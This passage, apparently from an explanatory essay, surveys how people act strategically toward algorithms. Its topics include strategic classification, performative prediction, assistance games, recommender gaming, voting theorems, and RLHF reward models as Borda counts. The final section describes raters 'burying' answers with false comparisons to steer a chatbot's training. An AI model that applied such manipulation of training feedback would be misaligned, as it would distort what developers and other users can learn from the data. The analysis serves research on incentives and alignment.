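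They tested this with data on 290 people, 300 coats and the ratings that each person gave to 40 of them. In their simulation, each shopper remembered some of the coats she had tried and adjusted her profile until the system's predictions matched her experience. A learning method that anticipated these adjustments was up to 6.4 percent more accurate than a standard method when shoppers remembered 24 coats, though the standard method benefited from the adjustments too. Real shoppers would probably not know how to edit their profiles as well as the simulated ones did.

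If the designer and the people being judged do share the same interests, the designer should explain the system as clearly as possible, because people can only help it if they know how it works. But shared interests don't guarantee a good result. In the model of Haupt and colleagues, strategic users can still harm one another when the recommender's objective exactly matches theirs.

### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

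Predicting how people will respond is difficult, and many companies instead retrain their systems on new data. If the college did this, it might start with a threshold of 50 and later find out which applicants had been qualified. Of the eleven who showed a score of exactly 50, ten would have faked it. The college would conclude that a score of 50 is a bad sign and raise the threshold to 51. The next year's applicants would fake their way to 51, and the college would raise the threshold again.

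The college would stop at 55. Eleven people would then show a score of exactly 55, six of them qualified and five not, so the college would do better to accept them all than to reject them all. It would have no reason to change the rule, even though it would make no mistakes with a threshold of 60. Milli and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this is true of a whole range of thresholds. The highest is the most accurate, but the lower ones are easier on qualified applicants.

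Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this process in general. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. This drops the exogeneity assumption, because the data now depend on the model. There are two different things a designer might look for:

- A stable model makes the smallest average error on the data that it causes. Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
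- An optimal model makes a smaller average error on its own data than any other model would make on the data that other model would cause.

The college's threshold of 55 is stable, and 60 is both stable and optimal. In other cases, the optimal model is not stable.

One of the paper's examples, adapted here to a bank with invented figures, shows how the two can differ. Borrowers in a risky group would default 70 percent of the time if the bank predicted a risk of 50 percent. A higher prediction brings a higher interest rate, which raises the default rate by one percentage point for every five the bank adds to its prediction. If the bank predicts 70 percent, 74 percent default. It retrains and predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. After a few more rounds, it settles on 75 percent. This model is stable, and its prediction is exactly right, because 75 percent of the borrowers then default.

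But the bank's average squared error would be smaller if it predicted 83 percent, even though only about 77 percent would then default. The higher default rate makes the outcome less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the overprediction adds. The optimal model is optimal only by the bank's measure of error, and a borrower would much prefer the stable one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions. The measure of error must change smoothly as the data change. Plotted against the model's settings, it must also curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, like a bowl with no flat or straight stretches, which mathematicians call strong convexity. Finally, a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. If β measures how strongly the data affect the direction of training, γ how sharply the error curves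 even where it curves least, and ε how strongly the data respond to the model, retraining is certain to settle down when

ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ times what it was. In the bank's case, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, so the prediction is off by 5 points, then 1, then 0.2. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

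A navigation app might forecast a clear road, and so many drivers take it that it jams. The retrained app then forecasts a jam, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. This cycle can go on forever. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use traffic to explain why the subject is broader than Goodhart's law, because the drivers only want to get home and aren't trying to manipulate the forecast.

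Even if retraining settles, it can settle on the worst possible setting. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which a company chooses a setting θ between −1 and 1. Its loss is ½θ² − θz, where lower is better and z is how people behave. People respond to the setting, so that z = 0.75θ (the general example allows other numbers in place of 0.75). At θ = 1, z is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. The company calculates from this data that lowering θ to 0.75 would improve the loss to −0.28. But when it lowers θ, z falls to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. In each further round, the company expects an improvement but the loss rises again, as θ approaches 0, where the loss is highest.

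At θ = 0, the company's model fits its data perfectly, and nothing in those data would show that the company had once done better. Miller and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber. They propose first estimating how people respond to different models, then choosing the model that will do best after people respond. That requires trying more than one model or knowing a good deal about people's costs.

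Recent theory has focused more on reaching stability under weaker conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) connects stability with no-regret learning, methods that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice would have. This makes it easier for a company to reach a point where it no longer has to keep revising its system as people adapt, but it could still settle on the wrong system.

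### What people do when an AI assesses them

In these models, people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, but real applicants often know only that an AI is involved. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

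The researchers began with a pilot study on Upwork, a freelancing website. They advertised two event planner jobs that were identical except that an AI would assess the applications for one and a human would assess them for the other. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average for the AI and 4.02 for the human. They wanted real work, but the evidence is weak because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, different sorts of people may have chosen to apply to an AI, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

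In Study 1, the researchers solved the assignment problem by randomly assigning 513 people to either an AI or a human assessor. Participants imagined applying to a fictitious college and were told that the assessor would judge how they approached a task, which the researchers deliberately didn't specify. On a seven-point scale, people facing the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor cared about analytical qualities.

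Comparing AI assessment with human assessment doesn't show which one distorts people's answers more. Study 3 therefore included a group who described themselves with no mention of assessment. Among the 1,138 people who completed both parts of the study, this group's average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. So people adjusted their answers for both, but more than twice as much for the AI. The unassessed answers are probably the closest thing to honest behaviour in these experiments, although people may flatter themselves even in an anonymous survey.

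The researchers then imagined an employer that accepts only people with an analytical score above 6. They calculated that 27 percent of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. AI assessment may not explain all of this, since some people near the threshold would cross it by answering a little differently on another day. Still, an employer that switched to AI assessment could hire different people without changing what it was looking for.

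In most of these studies, people had little to gain from their answers. In Study 4, however, the way 1,789 people ranked eight personal qualities would help decide whether they joined a pool of research participants. They still ranked analytical qualities higher when the judge was an algorithm than when it was a person. But it is easy to rank analytical qualities highly, and an employer who set a difficult reasoning test might see a much smaller effect.

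The best evidence that beliefs about AI cause the effect comes from two later experiments. In one, the researchers asked some participants to think of reasons their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants presented themselves much as people did when judged by a human. In the other, participants had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and they presented themselves as less analytical than people judged by a human. These results are more convincing than the link between beliefs and answers in Study 1 because the researchers changed only what people thought about the algorithm. The second instruction was a strong hint, though, and some participants may have just followed it.

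Real job applicants report something similar. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken game-based tests from Equalture, a company that makes recruitment software. Equalture had not told them whether a human or an algorithm would assess them, but most suspected it was mainly an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected this, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, though the correlation was weak (0.12). Goergen and colleagues also cite earlier reports of people rewriting their application materials to "beat the bots" and taking classes on how to get past AI hiring filters.

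### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

One defence against gaming is to keep the rule secret. If nobody knew that the college used scores, nobody would fake them, and a threshold of 50 would work perfectly. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but they don't consider it a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy gives an advantage to insiders who know how the system works. It also keeps the college from using the rule to encourage studying, since people can't work towards a standard they don't know.

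Another problem is that some people guess a secret rule wrong. Suppose the college secretly sets its threshold at 60, expecting qualified applicants to fake the points they need, but everyone thinks it is 55. Applicants with true scores from 45 to 54 fake their way to 55 and are still rejected. Those from 55 to 59 think they are safe and don't fake any points. The college rejects all ten qualified applicants with true scores below 60, all of whom it would have admitted if it had published the rule.

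*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who estimate an unpublished rule from examples, such as the features and results of earlier applicants. According to Levanon and Rosenfeld's summary, a designer who knows what people have guessed faces only the ordinary strategic classification problem. If the designer doesn't know, small errors in predicting how people will respond can grow until learning fails completely.

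The AI assessment effect shows that the guesses can be systematic. People in Study 1 were told nothing about what the AI valued, and most of them leaned the same way. Knowing more about AI in general may not help much. In a study of 1,166 Americans, the effect did not vary detectably with scores on an AI literacy test. If the AI ignores analytical style or values intuition, these applicants are distorting their answers for nothing and may be hurting their chances.

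Laws in Illinois and New York City, along with the European Union's AI Act, call on organisations to disclose that they use AI in assessment. Disclosing only this could make the problem worse, because people would expect an AI but have to guess what it measures. If organisations also disclosed what the system measures, applicants could at least aim at the real criteria instead of guessing. Employers would then have to choose criteria that are easier to meet by being good at the job than by pretending to be.

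## Why act strategically towards a system that is trying to help?

A job applicant has an obvious motive to impress an AI assessor, since she wants the job whether or not she is the best candidate. But people also have reasons to act strategically towards a machine whose only aim is to serve them. The machine has to infer what they want from their actions, so it can be worth their while to choose an action because of what the machine will learn from it.

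The standard model of this situation is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world over a series of rounds. The human knows θ, a quantity that describes what she wants, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. In each round, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Both try to maximize their total reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other.

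Inverse reinforcement learning is an older method in which a robot watches a person at work and looks for the goal that her behaviour serves best. The method assumes that she does the task as she would if no robot were there, which is another form of the exogeneity assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that someone who makes her morning coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. A robot would learn more if she showed it where she keeps the spare coffee, which she has no reason to do when she is alone.

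### A small sacrifice that pays

In their main example, a human makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that takes this choice at face value learns only that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely at the start, its best estimate is now 0.25, so it acts as if she much preferred staples and makes 90 of them, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on those the robot makes.

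In the best solution for both players, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), and the robot infers from this choice that θ is in that range. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Her choice is therefore strategic, but it isn't deceptive, because the robot interprets it correctly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns which parts of a grid are valuable by watching a human move around it. They tried 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot served the simulated human better after a demonstration designed to teach, which might visit two good areas, than after one that went straight to the best area and stayed there. It also learned best when it was programmed to assume that its teacher was good but not perfect. It learns nothing if it assumes the teacher behaves randomly,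 and if it assumes perfection, it can't distinguish between the many preferences that would lead to the same perfect route. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach, even when this means doing the task less well.

### Mistaking a task for a lesson

All this assumes that the two players understand each other, but a robot may not know whether a person is teaching or simply doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for the robot to mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching or the reverse.

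In one example, a robot needs to find out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine, and it watches a human walk to a place that she can reach equally well by either route. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If the grass is fine, she is equally likely to take either route when she only wants to get there, but she always takes the grass when she is teaching the robot.

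Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is only walking, it raises the probability that the grass is off limits from 1/2 to 2/3. If it assumes that she is teaching, it raises the probability to 1, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Mistaking a teacher for a walker therefore leaves the robot less sure than it could be, but the opposite mistake can make it certain that the grass is off limits when it isn't.

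Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never better than the first in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Call a human literal if she simply does the task, and a robot literal if it assumes that she does. Write U for the payoff of a human and a robot together. Then

U(teaching human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, robot that expects teaching)

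The first inequality holds because a teaching human adapts her actions to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would. The second holds because a literal robot is, by definition, the best partner for a literal human.

To test this, they used demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others lost them points, and each point was worth two cents. Some participants just played, while others knew that another person would learn from their route which colours were safe, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These teachers visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped back over them.

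As the theory predicted, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were simply playing than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, even with teachers, the literal robot did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model described only 70 percent of the teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this variation reduced the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching by about ten percentage points. That was not enough to explain the result, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

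A more accurate model of the teachers did not help either. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example in which the model that better predicts people's actions is worse at identifying their goals. In that example, however, the robot is also wrong about how common each goal is, and one error partly cancels the other. With the right proportions, the better predictor would also be better at identifying goals. The teachers also thought they were teaching a person, and they might have taught differently if they had known how a robot would interpret them.

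### A robot that people can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for robots that expect people to teach them. A corrigible machine is one that people can correct. In their example, a human and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more, the human first. There are two possible shapes. The wide one needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

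Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80 percent sure that she wants the tall one. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape therefore rises from 20 percent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 percent. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and finishes the tall shape. It would also have finished the tall shape if she had put her own block on top. Whenever a literal robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, she can't get the wide one with either move.

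A robot that expects the human to teach it reasons that if she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, since that move is never right for the wide shape and would leave no doubt. It concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape, and puts its own block at the side too. The human can now get whichever shape she wants, however wrong the robot was at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games like this one, a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible result.

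The proof requires each goal to have actions that signal only that goal, and the human must be able to take them without losing any reward. The office-supplies game meets neither condition. The human must also be almost perfectly rational, and she must imagine that a literal robot would sometimes make mistakes. If she imagined one that never made mistakes, she would expect the tall shape whatever she did, and would have no reason to prefer one signal to the other.

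Which robot is the better partner still depends on the human. The table shows how often each human-robot pair would build the right shape if 80 percent of people wanted the tall shape and the robot knew this.

| | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that expects teaching | 60% | 100% |

In this example, the robot that expects teaching does better on average if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that such a robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control. But this responsiveness also leads to the 60 percent in the table, because literal humans who want the tall shape put their block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wide one. The paper's results come from calculations, not tests with people, so it is unclear how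 quickly people would learn to signal this way.

### Why a chess fan skips comedy

A video service learns from many people at once and interprets each person's record in the light of everyone else's. Haupt and colleagues model this in three steps:

1. The service commits to a policy, which is a rule for turning a record of what someone watched into a recommendation.
2. In an initial phase, which engineers call the cold start, the service shows a new user a random selection of items. She knows the policy and decides what to watch.
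3. The service recommends one kind of item based on her record.

The user's payoff is her total enjoyment during the initial phase and afterwards. The service has the same payoff, so it gains nothing by keeping her watching things she doesn't like. But it naively assumes that people in the initial phase watch whatever they like and nothing else. Her viewing record is also noisy, because it depends on which items she happened to see.

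A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose 70 of every 100 users of a video service are football fans and 30 are chess fans. They like 80 percent of the clips on their own subject and none on the other. Football fans also like every comedy clip, and chess fans like 80 percent of them. The service shows each new user a comedy clip, then a football or chess clip with equal probability. It then chooses one subject for the next ten clips. A clip that a user likes is worth 2 to her if it is about her own subject and 1 if it is comedy, and a clip she doesn't like is worth −1.

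If everyone watches only what they like, the service can easily tell which of the two someone prefers if they watched football or chess. Those who watched only the comedy clip include 42 football fans and about 14 chess fans, so the service shows all of them football. Anyone who watched nothing must be a chess fan, so the service shows them chess.

| What a chess fan does | Payoff in the initial phase | Chance of getting chess later | Total payoff |
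|---|---|---|---|
| Watches what she likes | 1.6 | 52% | 9.9 |
| Also watches chess clips she finds dull | 1.5 | 60% | 11.1 |
| Skips all comedy | 0.8 | 100% | 16.8 |

Watching a dull chess clip lowers a chess fan's payoff by 1 but guarantees her ten more chess clips, so she gains by exaggerating her love of chess. She gains even more by skipping comedy. When the comedy clip comes up, she doesn't know whether a chess clip will follow. If none does, she will avoid ten football clips only if she has watched nothing. Football fans have no reason to change their behaviour.

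Once all the chess fans do this, the service's records show them never watching comedy. A modest difference in taste now looks like a complete one, so watching comedy becomes even stronger evidence to the service that someone is a football fan.

Haupt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, users who care enough about later recommendations will distort what they watch. The service must recommend at least two kinds of item, no user can be indifferent between them, and every user must like some but not all items of each kind. In the paper's example, minority users avoid mainstream items they like and behave more stereotypically than their tastes warrant, while the majority behaves honestly. With two groups, a user never gains when the rest of her group distorts what it watches, and she may lose because the service forms an exaggerated picture of the group's tastes that is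 harder for her to match.

This strategic behaviour doesn't require a conflict of interest. The service is meant to show chess to every chess fan, and chess fans want it to know that they are chess fans. But it learns about them only from what they watch, so a chess fan has to skip something she would enjoy to show that she is one. The robot in the office-supplies game learned to interpret the human's sacrifice correctly, but the naive service takes the skipped comedy clip as evidence that she dislikes comedy.

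### Can the service make this unnecessary?

One solution is for the service to anticipate strategic behaviour when it designs its policy. Haupt and colleagues prove that this works at least as well as the naive approach, but the service needs to know people's real tastes, and much of its data comes from people who are already steering it. Haupt and colleagues suggest that likes and follows are a cleaner source, because a user can press a button without giving up anything she enjoys. But likes may also be distorted, since people in the music-player experiment pressed the button more often when they thought it counted.

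The paper also proposes three remedies that require less knowledge of people's tastes. One is for the service to act as though the minority were larger than it is, much as engineers copy examples from a rare group to balance a dataset. A chess fan with an unclear record would then be more likely to get chess. Haupt and colleagues show that the minority can gain from this but accept that total welfare may fall. In the example, football fans outnumber chess fans by about three to one among users who watched only comedy, so showing these users chess would create about three new mistakes for each one it corrected.

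Another remedy is for the service to promise not to learn from mainstream items such as comedy clips, as if users watched them in incognito mode. Chess fans could then watch comedy freely. Some people would probably welcome this. In the survey by Haupt and colleagues, 28 of 100 TikTok users said they would watch a wider range of content, or more of what they currently avoid, in a mode that kept no record. Another 14 said they would change nothing because they wanted a personalised feed.

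But the service also relied on skipped comedy clips to identify chess fans. If it ignored comedy, it would have no information about a chess fan who had not seen a chess clip, and would show her football. Even if she watched every chess clip she was shown, her total payoff would fall from 16.8 to 9.5. This worse outcome is an equilibrium only because the service has promised not to use the information about comedy. Haupt and colleagues find a similar loss in later recommendations in their own example. They nevertheless claim that such promises cannot lead to a new and worse equilibrium, because restricting the service's choices never creates new equilibria, but this is not true of games in general.

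The service could also change the initial selection. If it showed every new user a comedy clip, a football clip and a chess clip, a chess fan could identify herself by watching the chess clip, however dull, and still enjoy the comedy. Her total would be 18.2, compared with 17.6 if she skipped comedy. This is the best of the three remedies in the example, but the service has to balance showing clips people like against showing clips that distinguish one group from another. Nearly everyone likes comedy, so watching it reveals little, while a chess clip reveals a lot but bores most people. A real service also covers thousands of subjects and can't begin with a clip about each one.

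### Algorithms that people can trust

Distorted records also cause trouble when a service changes its algorithm, as happened with the viewer who skipped comedies to get more horror films. If the company used the chess fans' records to decide whether to launch a comedy channel, it would expect them not to be interested, even though they like most comedy clips.

A more sophisticated model of its users may not help a platform. Cen and colleagues find that a platform can do worse when it has more user models to choose from, although a wider range normally improves performance. In their theory, users know which models the platform can choose from, so they can change their strategy when it adds new ones.

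Collecting a different kind of data may also fail. Cen and colleagues imagine that Facebook notices people using likes strategically and starts measuring how long they spend on each post. Once users find out, they may become just as strategic about how they scroll. Waiting longer before using the data is unlikely to solve the problem either. The theory assumes that people care about what the algorithm does with their behaviour, however long it takes.

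Cen and colleagues argue that platforms should instead remove the reason to be strategic. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to behave strategically and guarantees them an average payoff of at least κ, where κ is zero or more. The guarantee is needed because a useless algorithm could easily meet the first condition. A service that openly chose songs at random would give listeners no reason to skip songs they liked, but few people would want to use it. The definition draws on the idea of trust as "encapsulated interest", in which I trust you because I believe you have reason to look after my interests.

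They suggest letting users choose from several algorithms and tell the platform what they want. A chess fan who could select a chess feed from a menu would not need to skip comedy to get one. The company would also learn from her choice what she disliked about its standard feed. But a menu is less useful to someone who selects the feed she thinks is good for her and then spends the evening on something else.

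### The cost of steering

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose rational side decides whether to play an item and whose impulsive side decides how long she stays with it. The service wants people to spend as much time as possible on it, so its interests differ from hers.

One of the paper's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8, but she listens to calm music for 20 minutes and to the singer for 40. If she plays whatever the service suggests, it will keep suggesting the singer because she listens for longer. If she accepts the singer less than half the time, the service gets less than 20 minutes on average from suggesting the singer, so it does better to suggest calm music.

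In Shirali's model, users commit to a strategy first and the service responds. Shirali reverses the order in the models of Haupt and Cen, arguing that modern services have enough data to learn how each type of user behaves. What she has to give up to steer the service depends on the other users. If enough of the audience is like her, the service suggests calm music from the start and she never has to refuse anything. If most of the audience prefers the singer, the service starts with the singer and she has to refuse that first suggestion. Her refusal identifies her because the singer's other fans never refuse.

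Refusing costs her 8 immediately and gains her 2 in each later round. It is worthwhile only if the number of rounds she plans for, including the present one, is greater than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

where r is what each kind of music is worth to her. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to plan for more than 20 rounds. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting option is almost as good as the one she wants, although she also has less to gain from each success.

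If she doesn't plan far enough ahead, she plays the singer every time. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user to its own objective. The user's total loss keeps growing for as long as she uses the service, whereas a user who plans far enough ahead loses only a fixed amount at the start.

The service could make steering easier with a button that lets her show she doesn't want the singer. Suppose pressing it takes 0.5 units of effort. Because pressing it shows her preference, she no longer has to refuse the singer outright and can play the first suggestion almost half the time. The number of rounds she must plan for falls from 5 to 3.25.

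The model assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the service knows everyone's strategy. Shirali does not test it on real users, so these thresholds are not estimates of how far ahead real listeners must plan. In the model, though, the burden of steering falls on the user, and it is heaviest for people with unusual tastes. Those who don't plan ahead never get the service to do what they want. A company could help them by adding the button or by aiming for something other than listening time. But with the button, a user who plans for four rounds would replace 40 minutes of the singer with 20 minutes of calm music, so a company that earns money from listening time would lose money by offering it.

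## Why does a system shared by many people reward misreporting?

A video service can show different videos to different people. Other systems have to behave the same way for everyone, which gives each person a reason to pull the system towards what she wants. Suppose three colleagues share an AI assistant and must settle how long its answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ann and Ben want 4, and Cho wants 7. The assistant asks each of them for a number and uses the average.

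If all three are honest, the setting is 5. Cho can raise it to 6 by asking for 10. If Ann and Ben respond by asking for 1 each, the setting falls to 4, and none of the three reports is true. Nobody can now gain by changing only their own report, because Ann and Ben have exactly what they want and Cho is already asking for the maximum. Cho was better off when everyone was honest, but if she alone went back to asking for 7, the setting would drop to 3.

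One harm is that the group gets the wrong setting. Say each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the setting and her wish. The total is then 6 at a setting of 5, which is the lowest possible, and 9 at either 4 or 6. (If dissatisfaction is the plain distance, 4 is the best setting for the group, which is one reason some designers prefer the median to the average.)

The other harm is that the reports are no longer much use for learning what anyone wants. Cho would have ended up asking for 10 whether she wanted 5 or 9. Ann and Ben, who want the same thing, could also have held the setting at 4 by asking for 0 and 2, and would then have seemed to disagree. If the company later built an assistant for Cho alone, it could learn from these records only that she wants longer answers than her colleagues do.

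### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer rule than averaging might seem to be the answer. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a large class of rules can't remove the problem. Their theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking of some alternatives and pick a single winner. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) includes a version with these conditions:

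- There are at least three alternatives, and each of them wins for some combination of rankings.
- Each person may rank the alternatives in any order, without ties.
- The rule does not involve chance, so the same rankings always produce the same winner.

Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's first choice always wins.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two alternatives. Majority voting is then strategyproof, because voting against your favourite can only help the other one. The theorem also doesn't apply to the assistant's length scale. Someone who wants a 4 will prefer 5 to 9, so some rankings never occur, and this allows a median rule to be strategyproof. Where the theorem does apply, it implies only that at least one person can gain by lying in at least one situation.

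*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof based on decisive groups. A group is decisive if an alternative wins whenever all the group's members put it first, whatever everyone else says. Everyone together forms a decisive group. Ninjbat shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one, so repeating this step eventually leaves one person, the dictator.

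To see how a group shrinks, suppose Ann, Ben and Cho are choosing a style for the assistant, and Ann and Ben are a decisive pair. They rank the styles like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | brief | detailed | humorous |
| Ben | humorous | detailed | brief |
| Cho | brief | detailed | humorous |

An earlier step in the proof shows that the winner must be brief or humorous, since nobody puts detailed first. If humorous wins, Ben's first choice has won although Ann and Cho both put it last. Humorous must then keep winning whatever Ann and Cho report. If Cho could make it lose by submitting a different report, she would have had a reason to do so, since she prefers any other winner. A further step shows that the other styles must also win whenever Ben puts them first.

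If brief wins, Ann is the dictator. Suppose she moves detailed to the bottom of her ranking and Cho moves it to the top of hers. Detailed can't win, because Ann prefers humorous and could make it win by joining Ben in ranking it first, since the two of them are decisive. Humorous can't win either, because Cho ranks it last and could bring back brief by returning to her old ranking. So brief still wins. After a few more changes of this kind, brief wins even though Ben and Cho both rank it last.

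Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance. A strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships, in which only one person's report counts, and rules in which only two alternatives can win. If it also never picks an alternative when everyone prefers another, it must be a lottery over dictatorships alone. The simplest such lottery draws one person's report at random and follows it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this as its main example of a strategyproof method. The draw would set the length of the assistant's answers to 4 with probability two-thirds and to 7 otherwise. Everyone could safely be honest, but total dissatisfaction would average 12, twice as much as at a setting of 5.

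### Robots that learn from several people

A robot that learns by watching people doesn't ask for rankings, but Fickinger and colleagues show that much the same theorem applies to it. In their model, several people each demonstrate what they want before the robot acts for the whole group. Each person's payoff is

α × (reward from her own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the robot does later)

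The number α measures how much the demonstration matters for its own sake to the person giving it. When α is small, the demonstration is little more than a vote on what the robot should do. Fickinger and colleagues looked for methods that give every person a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. They conclude that if α is small enough and the method doesn't involve chance, either one person decides everything or the robot has only two possible courses of action. This holds even if the best strategy is allowed to be dishonest.

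They also ran a simulation of what happens when demonstrations do matter for their own sake. Two simulated people each walked 40 steps through a 5-by-6 grid. Each square had some amount of three features, and each person had weights for how much she valued them. The robot pooled the two paths, used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a single set of weights from them, and planned its own route to match. A program searched for the best path for one person, whose weights were 0.9, 1 and 0, given the other's path.

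Her honest path was the best one when the other person valued only the first feature, which she also liked, but the program found a better one when the other person valued only the third, which was worth nothing to her.

The program's method resembles what Cho did. The robot's estimate depends roughly on the average of the two paths, so the program aimed for

2 × (the features she wants the robot to collect) − (the features on the other person's path)

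If Cho shared the assistant only with Ann, the same formula would give a request of 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. In the grid, overshooting like this reduces a person's reward on her own walk, and the program balanced this loss against what she gained from the robot. The experiment covers only two cases on one small grid, and the person knew exactly what the other had done. It shows that an incentive to mislead can remain even when demonstrating misleadingly reduces a person's own reward, but not how common that incentive is.

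### Chatbot training as an election

In RLHF, the developer usually fits one reward model to the comparisons from all the raters, as though one person had made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.

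The result follows from how the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data. Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the best-fitting scores are those that predict each answer's actual total number of wins. If every answer appears in equally many comparisons, an answer with more wins must get a higher score, whichever answers it beat.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80 percent of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the information has a value of −1 to each of them, because it wastes their time, and 20 to each low-income student, its average value is 3.2. But the chatbot learns to leave it out because most raters prefer answers without it. The Borda count ranks answers by their average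 benefit under some conditions, such as when raters' tastes vary in the same way for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always do so.

A low-income student can't show in a comparison how much she needs the information. But if she understood the training, she could help the answer that contains it by choosing poor answers over its popular competitors. Voting theorists call this burying. Suppose five raters each compare all six pairs of four answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. The table shows how many comparisons each answer wins.

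| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five raters are honest | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| One supporter of B puts A last | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| All five put their favourite's rival last | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

One rater can change the winner from A to B by reporting that C and D are better than A, which she knows is false. She can still tell the truth about which of A and B is better, and A still beats B by three votes to two when raters compare them directly. If all five raters use the same tactic, C wins, although they all think it is worse than both A and B.

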